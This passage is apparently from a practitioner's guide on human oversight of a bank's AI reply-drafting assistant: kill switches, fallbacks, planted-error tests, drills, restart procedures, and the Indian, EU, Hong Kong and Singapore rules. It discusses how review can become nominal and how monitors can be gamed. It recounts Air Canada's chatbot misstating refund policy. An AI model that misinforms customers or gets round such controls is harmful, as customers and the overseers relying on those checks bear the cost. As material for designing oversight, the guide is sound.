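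A second supplier gives less protection against wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The bank shouldn't rely on the second model to be right when the first is wrong, although it can be.

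Changing models in the middle of a conversation can cause new problems. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, let one model write all but the last turn of a conversation and another finish it. On an instruction-following test, the second model's success rate ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when it wrote the whole conversation itself. Only a quarter of the 72 combinations showed a statistically clear effect, and many of those were improvements. In a second test, the new model sometimes stuck to its predecessor's answers despite having access to the source text. At the bank, a replacement model might therefore repeat the old overdraft fee because yesterday's reply to the same customer quoted it. The bank should remove suspect replies from the history before it hands over a conversation.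 Khraishi and colleagues, most of whom work for the bank NatWest, also recommend replaying past conversations through the replacement before relying on it.

Templates avoid these problems. Staff write the text once, and a program inserts the current fee from the accounting system, so the fee can't be invented. But a template can't help a customer who wants to know whether an overdraft or a loan would be cheaper. For those messages the bank needs people, or it has to answer only urgent questions and tell everyone else how long they will wait.

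### How many people manual work takes

Assume that staff need six minutes to write a reply themselves and work a ten-hour day.

| What the bank turns off | Messages per day | Hours of work | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drafting model | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Refund requests (12% of messages) | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |
| Questions that use the fee table (6%) | 600 | 60 | 6 |

These numbers leave no slack. At the 83% load that kept the review queue short, refund requests would need 15 people instead of 12.

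The bank has sixteen people who know the work, and eight of them are reviewing at any time. If the bank loses the drafting model, there is nothing left to review, so all sixteen can write replies. They manage 1,600 a day, which leaves 8,400 customers without an answer. Answering them all would take another 84 trained people, and nobody keeps that many in reserve. If the bank isolates only refund requests, eight people still have to review the other replies. The remaining eight can write 800 replies a day, so the bank is at least four people short, but it can cover that gap by training a few colleagues from its branches. If it isolates only the fee table, the eight are enough.

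In general, when a part of the service that handles a share m of the messages is off, it takes 100·m people to do its work by hand. With eight people free, the bank can handle up to 8% of messages this way, so it should divide the service until each part that might need manual work is below that share or has a fallback that doesn't depend on people.

Dividing it much further gains little. Splitting refund requests into two equal halves would save the work of six people, or $2,700, on a day when only one half is faulty. If that happens four days a year, the split saves $10,800, but the bank has to build and test another switch, which may have a bug like the one in Cloudflare's. The split is worth more if the bank doesn't have six people available, because otherwise 600 customers a day would go without an answer.

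Division by subject also doesn't help when a component that every subject shares fails. If the drafting model fails, it fails for fees, refunds and savings accounts alike, and the bank can't hire enough people to do its work. This component needs an automatic fallback more than any other. One option is to let a second model answer a tenth of the messages every day. Keeping two prompts up to date takes some effort, but the bank would know that its fallback works, and roughly how well.

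### Staff who are out of practice

The six-minute figure depends on staff still knowing how to do the work. AWS warns that staff may no longer have the skill to take over from an AI system when it fails, and advises companies to keep both fallback systems and people ready.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out growths in the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the two groups of patients differed, the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures, such as the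 detection of advanced growths, didn't clearly fall.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after its removal. The margin of error allows for a drop to about 23%, so the trial contradicts the Polish result less firmly than it seems to.

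Experiments with easier tasks show that using an AI assistant briefly can be enough to make people perform worse without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some people an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems and then took it away without warning. They solved 71% of the next three problems, compared with 77% for people who never had the assistant. Those who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may not be an effect of the AI, although the two groups had done about equally well beforehand.

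A reviewer who approves finished drafts is more like the people who asked for answers. Support staff who write their own replies with AI suggestions may cope better when the AI is down. At one software company, they handled chats faster during outages than they had before the AI was introduced, though outages were rare and the estimates are rough.

The bank shouldn't estimate its capacity to write replies manually from how quickly staff correct AI drafts. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well they did without it. If staff needed eight minutes per reply instead of six, refund requests would take 16 people and the full service would take 133.

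The sixteen staff already answer rejected cases by hand, but those are mostly unusual. Each of them could also write ten ordinary replies a week without seeing a draft. This would take 16 hours in total, or $720 a week, and give the bank up-to-date figures for how long a reply takes and how often staff get it wrong.

### Bringing the component back

Service often returns before anyone has repaired the fault. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents it examined at Microsoft, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code, because engineers under time pressure preferred quick measures such as a rollback. These measures are sensible during an incident, but the next version may still contain the bug. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, advises companies to set separate targets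 for restoring a service and for restoring trust in its outputs, and to decide in advance what evidence they will require before letting a system act by itself again.

At the bank, one named person should make that decision, with a deputy to cover holidays. This person shouldn't be the manager responsible for response times or anyone from the team that repaired the component, who will want to see it working. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) similarly calls for the people who validate a model to be independent of those who develop, own or use it.

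The team first replays the stopped cases. It should run each message several times, because a third of the errors in the earlier replay disappeared by luck. If a faulty component had a two-in-three chance of getting each message wrong, it would still answer a given message correctly three times in a row about 4% of the time. The team should also include messages that the old version answered well, since a repair can break those.

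Next, the component **runs unseen beside the fallback**, drafting a reply to every live message about fees while staff write the replies that customers receive. Software compares the amounts in the two, and a person reviews the differences, some of which will be staff mistakes. The refund tool must stay disconnected. If none of the 600 drafts in a day quotes a wrong fee, the true error rate is very probably below 0.5%. The day costs the bank $2,700 for the six people still answering by hand. It can't show how the component handles a customer's follow-up question, because no customer has seen its drafts.

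The component then **serves a small share of customers**, such as a random 10% of fee questions, and a person approves every reply. At 60 replies a day, this gives about 250 in a little over four days. If the error rate is the usual 2% and reviewers catch 60% of errors, they would find about three. The bank could decide in advance to return to the fallback if they find seven. A sound component would reach that limit by chance about 3% of the time, and one that got 10% of replies wrong would stay below it less than 1% of the time. The count should include only confirmed errors, because reviewers will also reject a dozen or so correct replies. If the component passes, the bank raises its share in steps and restores the normal threshold last.

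The procedure takes about a week. That is workable when six people can cover the gap, but the bank can't leave 8,400 customers a day unanswered that long while it tests the drafting model. In that case it should start with subjects where an error does little harm, such as branch opening hours, and run the slower test on refunds and fees.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

A recovery can overload a system that has just started working again, as happened to Google on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the outage, which disrupted Ventrata's checkout and payments.

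The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added new code to it, region by region. The rollout didn't expose the fault because the code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. On 12 June, someone added a policy of that kind with blank fields. The policy spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

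| Time after the crash | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the fault |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause |
| 25 minutes | The off switch for the new code is ready |
| 40 minutes | The switch has reached all regions, and the smaller ones begin to recover |

Google had built the switch together with the new code, and the switch worked. But in some larger regions, Service Control's many copies restarted at once and overloaded the database table they all read. Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

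The standard protection is randomised exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. Each copy waits for a random time before it tries again, and the range of possible waits doubles after every failure. This spreads out the retries without any coordination. Fallback capacity can also become overloaded. In another Google incident, in August 2026, automatic rerouting failed to spread traffic properly across the alternatives, and Google Cloud reports that the volume exceeded the available bandwidth.

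After a restart, the bank's reviewers would limit how quickly it could clear the backlog. Suppose the drafting model is off for a day and 8,400 messages go unanswered. Once it is back, it can draft all the replies within minutes, and the screen will flag about 840 of them on top of the usual 100 an hour. Eight reviewers can handle only 20 extra replies an hour, so they would need 42 hours, or more than four working days. With all sixteen reviewing, it would take six hours. The bank should feed the old messages in no faster than the reviewers can handle the flagged replies, starting with the most urgent messages. Closer review after a restart also lengthens the queue, so the first day back is a bad time to clear the backlog.

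Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crash, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. The bank's holding messages normally go out through the sender, so if the sender is off, the bank needs another way to reach people, such as a notice in its app.

### Finding and repairing errors already sent

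Repairing the component doesn't correct the wrong answers customers have already received. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

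In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The sum is small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the bank would be in the same position if it corrected its fee table and then charged the new fee to customers who had relied on the old one.

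To find those customers, the bank needs records of which documents went into each reply. Leach recommends an inventory of the models, data and tools in every workflow, partly because it shows which decisions to review after a fault. In the opening example, reviewers stopped 300 wrong replies in five days and missed 200. The table was used in 600 drafts a day, so the bank has to find those 200 among the roughly 2,700 replies that went out.

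Reading all 2,700 replies again would take 180 hours, and reviewers would miss some of the errors a second time. A program can search for the old amount instead, so people need to read only the replies that mention the overdraft fee without giving a figure, such as "the fee hasn't changed". The search has to start from the day the fee changed, which may be long before anyone noticed the fault. It should also cover actions that staff or software took based on a wrong reply, such as turning down a complaint because the charge didn't match the old table.

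The bank then ranks the 200 customers by how much harm it can still prevent or undo. The numbers in each group are assumed.

| Customer's situation | Number | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Has already paid the new, higher fee | 30 | Refunds the difference and explains why |
| Is overdrawn or close to it | 50 | Phones the same day |
| Hasn't used the overdraft | 110 | Sends a correction within two days |
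| Has closed the account | 10 | Writes a letter and pays back any difference |

Contacting all 200 customers who got a wrong answer takes six minutes each and costs $900 in total. If a correction after several days prevents only $50 of the $200 loss per error, correcting all 200 still saves $10,000. Writing to all 2,700 customers would be simpler, but it would worry the 2,500 who had the right answer, and many of them would write back with questions. The correction should state the wrong figure, the right one and what the customer can do now. Staff should write it themselves, because the component that made the mistake may not have passed its tests yet.

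Actions are harder to take back than statements. Leach cites a survey by Rubrik Zero Labs in which 88% of security leaders wanted an undo button for the actions of AI agents but had little confidence in their existing tools. Rubrik contributed to Leach's article, and security companies would like to meet the need its survey describes. No button can fully undo a payment. If the bank wrongly refused a refund, it can pay now, with interest. If it wrongly granted one, taking back the $35 may push the customer into an overdraft and trigger another fee. For small amounts, the bank should usually let the customer keep the money.

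A mass reversal also needs a separate decision, because one mistake in the list of affected accounts would harm hundreds of customers at once. The bank can reverse ten cases, have someone check those accounts, and then reverse the rest.

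## Testing the arrangement and meeting the rules

The bank now has reviewers, switches, a fallback and a gateway that holds replies. An auditor or regulator usually sees only documents describing these controls, and a bank whose reviewers approve everything without reading it could produce the same documents.

An outsider can learn more from a small test. The outsider writes ten wrong replies, the bank mixes them into the review queue, and the gateway discards any that reviewers approve. Ten replies are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but if reviewers catch none, the true rate is very probably below 26%. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 tests. The outsider can then pick a component and ask the person on duty to turn it off. If that person first has to find out who is allowed to do so, the bank is not ready to use the switch in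 an incident.

### What to measure

The bank needs seven measures. The figures in the last column follow from its assumed numbers.

| Measure | How the bank calculates it | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong replies that reviewers stop or correct, divided by wrong replies they see | 84 of 140, or 60% |
| False-stop rate | Correct replies that reviewers stop, divided by correct replies they see | 43 of 860, or 5% |
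| Error rate among unreviewed replies | Errors found in the sample, divided by replies read, then by the detection rate | 24 / 6,000 / 0.6, or 0.67% |
| Time to detect | From the first wrong reply until a person or an alarm recognises a fault | Measured in drills and incidents |
| Time to hold | From recognition until no more suspect replies go out | Same |
| Time to isolate | From recognition until the component no longer affects customers | Same |
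| Time to recover | From isolation until the repaired component is back in normal service | Same |

A bank that publishes its reviewers' 60% detection rate should add that they stop only 42% of all errors, because 60 of the 200 daily errors never reach them.

The bank has to measure detection time from the first wrong reply, which it can usually find only afterwards, in its records. Anthropic started correcting its 2025 routing fault six days after complaints jumped, but thirty days after the fault began.

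These times also show where an improvement would help most. If a fault produces r wrong drafts an hour, the number produced before the hold is

r · (time to detect + time to hold)

If the AI writes ten wrong drafts an hour, and the bank takes three hours to detect the fault and another half hour to hold the replies, there will be 35 wrong drafts, some of which reviewers will stop individually. Halving the time to hold replies would prevent two or three of them, while halving the time to detect the fault would prevent 15. A bank that takes days to detect faults would therefore gain little by investing in a faster switch.

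### How many errors to plant

Planted errors, which also help reviewers stay attentive, are the most direct way to measure the detection rate, because the bank knows how many there are. Chance still affects the result. If the bank plants n errors and the true detection rate is d, then 95% of the time the measured rate will be within m of the true one, where

m = 1.96 · √(d · (1 − d) / n)

Solving this for n gives

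n = 1.96² · d · (1 − d) / m²

For a rate of 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92. The bank doesn't know the rate in advance, but n is highest at a rate of 50%, where it is 96, so planting 100 errors is enough whatever the rate is.

| Margin around a 60% detection rate | Errors to plant |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 23 |
| 10 points | 92 |
| 5 points | 369 |
| 3 points | 1,024 |

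The bank needs 92 planted errors to measure a detection rate within the ten-point margin. It plants 200 a day, so it has enough for the overall rate by early afternoon, but measuring separate rates takes longer because each needs its own 92. If the bank divides the planted errors equally among five kinds, such as wrong fees and wrongly refused refunds, measuring all five rates takes three days. If sixteen people share the reviewing, measuring a rate for each person takes eight days. Comparing two rates requires more planted errors than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a new review screen has raised detection from 60% to 67%, the bank needs about 740 planted errors with each screen.

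Planting errors also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Adding 200 planted errors to 1,000 flagged replies raises the share of replies with errors from 14% to 28%. A bank that plants errors for a week and measures a 67% detection rate should not expect that rate to last after it stops.

This matters most for the sample of unflagged replies, which contains only about two errors in 300. Adding 92 errors in one day would make checking the sample a completely different task. The bank can instead add three a day, though this still more than doubles the number of errors and a usable figure then takes 31 days.

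False stops can be measured without planting test replies. On a normal day reviewers reject about 127 of the flagged replies, and a second, more careful reader can recheck those rejections in eight and a half hours. If 43 of the 127 were correct, the false-stop rate is 5%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. The check costs about $380, so running it once a month is probably often enough.

Planted errors can't show how reviewers handle a kind of error that nobody has thought of. For example, someone who plants an outdated overdraft fee already knows that fees go out of date. Planted errors also don't test what happens after a reviewer has rejected the same mistake five times, which depends on engineers, switches and the people who take over the work.

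### A drill from start to finish

In a drill, the bank deliberately breaks one component and watches what happens. To avoid misinforming real customers, two organisers set up test accounts that send ten questions an hour about overdrafts, and connect them to a copy of the document index with a wrong fee in it. The gateway discards every reply to a test account, even if a reviewer approves it. Apart from the organisers, only one senior manager knows about the drill, and that manager can end it if a real fault occurs.

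The test uses the real switch, so when the engineer on duty turns off the fee topic, real customers' questions about fees also go to staff. All the times below are assumptions.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The organisers connect the test accounts to the faulty index | |
| 9:50 | A reviewer reports that three rejected replies quote the same wrong fee | Time to detect: 50 minutes |
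| 10:00 | The reviewer has held all replies that used the fee table | Time to hold: 10 minutes |
| 10:25 | The engineer on duty has turned off the fee topic | Time to isolate: 35 minutes |
| 12:40 | The topic is back in normal service | Time to recover: 2 hours 15 minutes |

By 10:00 the assistant had drafted ten wrong replies and reviewers had rejected three of them. In a real incident, seven customers would have received the wrong fee, at a cost of $1,400. While the topic was switched off, staff spent 13.5 hours answering about 135 real questions, at a cost of roughly $600.

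The organisers should record whether a reviewer, an alarm or an engineer who happened to be looking at something else detected the fault, because only the first two are part of the arrangement. If the fault goes undetected for four hours, that is the most important finding of the day, but the drill should continue because the switch still needs testing. The organisers then tell the engineer on duty that some replies about fees are wrong, without naming the component, and time the rest of the drill.

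Next they check whether the switch turned off the right things. Some of the test messages should ask about overdrafts without using the word "overdraft", because a topic block can miss rephrased questions, as Google's did. The number of replies on other topics should stay the same. If it drops, the switch has cut off too much or has broken a component further along, as Cloudflare's did. If nobody has used a switch before, the bank should try it on 1% of messages first.

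During the fallback, the organisers check for practical problems. Staff may lack access to the fee table, or the holding message may promise an answer by a time that has already passed. The bank has eight people free for this work and needs six, but organisers running a drill at noon on a Saturday might find only three available.

The restart follows the steps the bank would use after a real fault, but it is shorter because everyone now knows what the fault was. Engineers restore the correct index, replay the test messages several times and show the results to the person who decides on restarts. Afterwards someone has to confirm that the switch is back in its normal position and that no copy of the faulty index remains, because a leftover copy could cause a real incident of the same kind.

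With one drill a month, the bank can test each of the six components twice a year. When it tests the drafting model, it should turn that model off for only a tenth of the messages and use the second model for those.

Passing a drill is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An arrangement that fails one time in five would still pass twelve drills in a row about 7% of the time. A failed drill is more useful because it usually reveals a specific fault to repair.

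### Signs that review is only nominal

An approval rate becomes useful evidence once an outsider also knows what share of the replies was wrong. The two together give the best detection rate that the reviewers could possibly have:

highest possible detection rate = share rejected / share wrong

Suppose 14% of the bank's flagged replies are wrong, and reviewers approve 99% of the flagged replies. Even if every rejection is justified, they catch only 1 in 14 errors, or about 7%.

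The outsider can check review times against reading speed. A customer's message of 100 words and a reply of 150 take about a minute to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. If half the approvals come within 15 seconds, reviewers are not reading the replies. The outsider should ask for the share of reviews below some minimum time rather than the average, because one case left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide the fast approvals.

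| Sign | What an outsider can ask for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all replies approved | A careful second reading of 200 approved replies | The replies are nearly all correct |
| Reviews too short for the text | The distribution of review times | The reviewer has to compare only one highlighted figure |
| More approvals when the queue is long | Detection of planted errors at busy and quiet hours | Busy hours bring simpler questions |
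| A switch that nobody has ever used | A demonstration | There has been no fault, though a drill could have used it |
| Held replies go out when time runs out | The number that went out this way last month | The bank chose this default for a few urgent cases |
| A threshold unchanged since launch | The calculation behind it | Costs and error rates really have stayed the same |
| Rejections that lead to no repair | The last five faults that reviewers reported | The errors had no common cause |

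Most of these signs are weak on their own. The unused switch is the easiest to check, since a demonstration takes minutes. Rejections that lead to no fix are perhaps the worst sign in the long run, because reviewers who see the same rejected fee return every day will conclude that reporting it is pointless.

An outside auditor should also be careful about announcing which sign they will look at. A manager who knows that the auditor distrusts a 99% approval rate can tell reviewers to reject more. Approval then falls to 95%, but reviewers catch no more errors, and more customers wait for replies that were fine. Planted errors are harder to game, provided the bank also measures false stops.

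### India's guidance on model risk

Regulators have begun to ask financial firms for human oversight and off switches. India's central bank published a draft on 24 June 2026 and took comments for a month. Its 2024 draft covered only models used in credit. The new one covers every model used by eleven kinds of regulated firm, including foreign banks and credit information companies (RBI, 2026).

The definition of a model is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that sets loan prices. At the bank, it would include the drafting model and very probably the screen that decides which replies people see. The screen would then need its own entry in the bank's model inventory and an independent validation. That is sensible because an unnoticed fault in the screen lets errors through without changing the reviewers' work.

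In the draft, the Reserve Bank of India asks for "robust human oversight" of AI models, which should include three things. First, the firm needs an arrangement that leaves people in command, which may be a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else. Second, it needs ways to override, suspend or deactivate the model, including kill switches. Third, people have to review outputs and decisions periodically for anomalies, which the bank would do by checking its sample of unflagged replies.

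Overseers should have enough expertise to challenge, override or escalate an output. The firm should take account of automation bias, excessive reliance on the model and decision fatigue. It should also review its oversight periodically, using its record of decisions, interventions, overrides, incidents and near misses. A wrong reply that a reviewer stops is surely a near miss, so a bank that doesn't log what its reviewers stop can't carry out this review.

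Other paragraphs of the draft support the same work:

| Subject | What the firm should have |
|---|---|
| Fallbacks | Manual work, a substitute or a backup for when a model is unavailable, degraded or failing |
| Changes | A log of versions and approvals, and a way to recover from a failed change |
| Models it can't fully explain | Stronger controls, such as ways to verify outputs before using them |
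| Customer-facing models | A notice that the customer is dealing with AI, the system's limits, and a human on request |
| Security of customer-facing models | Controls against malicious instructions in messages |

The mention of degradation matters because it covers silent faults as well as outages. The paragraph on models that a firm can't fully explain would apply to almost any language model. That paragraph doesn't require a person to do the verifying, so the automatic comparison with the accounting system should count.

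Firms remain accountable for models they buy and must validate them themselves, even if the supplier has already done so. The industry body DSCI notes in its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) that firms also have to assess the effects of the supplier's updates. A bank that rents its drafting model must therefore rerun its tests whenever the supplier changes the version, so it needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes.

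Under the draft, firms should review each model's risk tier at least once a year, submit validation reports within three months and keep retired models in the inventory for at least ten years. The paragraphs on oversight contain no numbers, so each firm decides how many errors its reviewers should catch, how long a reply may wait and how quickly the switch has to work. The draft also does not require a firm to be able to isolate a single component. One switch that turns off the whole assistant would fit the wording, even though the bank would then have to answer 10,000 messages a day by hand.

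The Reserve Bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes describes the same main elements: accountability for purchased models, independent validation, approval of high-risk models by a board committee, yearly review of risk tiers, and human oversight that addresses automation bias and decision fatigue. People must be able to intervene in a system and override, suspend or deactivate it. The article doesn't mention kill switches or compare the final text with the draft, so it doesn't show whether the Reserve Bank kept that phrase. The wording would make little practical difference, because the ability to deactivate a system at once is a kill switch. More requirements for AI may follow, but there is no timetable.

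The text is guidance on what firms "should" do, and the Reserve Bank's binding Directions take precedence where the two conflict. A supervisor can still ask a bank why it has departed from the guidance.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's rule is law, but it applies to fewer systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, which include software for judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection, and a reply assistant that explains fees would not normally be high-risk either. If the bank let the assistant assess who may have an overdraft, the assistant would probably become high-risk.

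Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model has both sets of duties.

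A "safe state" requires more than stopping, a point the Indian draft covers in its paragraph on fallbacks. A Waymo car stuck at a dark junction has stopped, but not safely. For the refund tool, a safe state would mean that no payment is half finished and no customer has a message promising money that won't arrive.

The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a modest aim, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed wrong advice despite their training in AI. A provider could meet the wording with a warning in the manual, but only measuring how often overseers catch wrong outputs would show whether the warning had any effect.

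Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For all other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

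### Hong Kong and Singapore

In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sent all the banks and deposit-taking companies it authorises a circular with guiding principles for customer-facing generative AI, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It builds on principles from 2019 for older kinds of AI. According to Shen's report in the *South China Morning Post*, under the circular customers should be able to opt out, models should not put groups of consumers at an unfair disadvantage, and boards and senior managers remain accountable for every decision the AI drives. Shen describes Hong Kong's AI guidelines as non-binding.

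The law firm Timothy Loh LLP adds that the HKMA wants a human in the loop while customer-facing use is at an early stage. The firm generated that summary with AI, so a bank should check the circular itself before relying on it. If the summary is right, the principle doesn't specify when the early stage ends. The bank could base this on results, for example by requiring human approval of every reply on a new subject until reviewers have read 500 and the estimated error rate is below the threshold.

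An opt-out also affects staffing. If 5% of the bank's customers wanted a human to write their replies, the bank would need five people to handle 500 messages a day. Those people would also be in practice at writing replies when a component failed, which would offset a little of the opt-out's cost.

In March 2026 the HKMA and the regulators for securities, insurance and pensions announced a larger sandbox in which firms can try out generative AI systems under supervision (HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA, *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, 2026). Such a trial would be a good time to plant errors and test the switches, before many customers depend on the service.

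Singapore's rules are newer and broader. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. They therefore cover a reply assistant whether it writes to customers directly or only drafts for staff. The guidelines set out what MAS expects, and firms may adapt them to their own risks. Firms also answer for AI that others develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

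Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists two starting dates for the Singapore regulator's requirements. Those for oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those for capability and for controls over a system's life cycle start on 7 October 2028. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) gives only the 2027 date, as the deadline.

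"Oversight" in the first phase probably means supervision by the board and management. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) shows that the November 2025 proposal grouped human oversight of a particular system with testing and fairness, under the life-cycle controls. If MAS kept that grouping, the later date applies to the bank's reviewers. Waiting for that date would be unwise because customers are getting the replies now.

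MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Any resulting guidance could affect the refund tool more than the drafting of replies, because the tool issues small refunds without waiting for approval.

| | Whom it covers | What it requires of human control | What it leaves to the firm |
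|---|---|---|---|
| India | Eleven kinds of regulated financial firm | Oversight; the power to override, suspend or deactivate | In or on the loop; all error rates and times |
| EU, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems in any industry | The power to override outputs and stop the system safely | All numbers except two people for biometric matches |
| Hong Kong | Banks and deposit-taking companies | An opt-out; reportedly a human in the loop at an early stage | When the early stage ends; error rates |
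| Singapore | All financial institutions | Clear accountability and controls in proportion to risk | How to apply the controls to each system |

### Filling in the missing numbers

A bank could meet most of these requirements with reviewers who catch only 5% of errors and a switch that needs a day to take effect. Regulators leave these numbers open because the right detection rate for refunds would make no sense for branch opening hours. The bank therefore has to choose its own numbers and be able to defend them.

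Each review in the flagged queue costs $3.60, including idle time, and false stops add about 86 cents. If reviewers caught every faulty output, each review would prevent $28 of expected loss, so they must catch at least $4.46 / $28, or 16%, of faulty outputs for the queue to be worth running. The bank should act well before detection falls that low, because every ten percentage points of detection are worth $2,800 a day.

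| Number | The bank's limit (assumed) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate in the flagged queue | At least 50% | A fall from 60% lets 14 more errors through each day |
| False-stop rate | At most 8% | Each extra point costs about $170 a day |
| Time to hold a suspect group of replies | 10 minutes | The fee fault costs about $330 every ten minutes |
| Time to isolate a component | 60 minutes | Microsoft expects a first containment step within that time |
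| Drills | One a month | Each component gets two a year |

The bank should decide beforehand what happens when it misses a limit. If detection stays below 50% for a week, it could take the least risky replies out of the queue so that reviewers have more time for the rest. If a switch fails in a drill, the bank could stop changing that component until the switch works, because it is most likely to need the switch when it makes a change.
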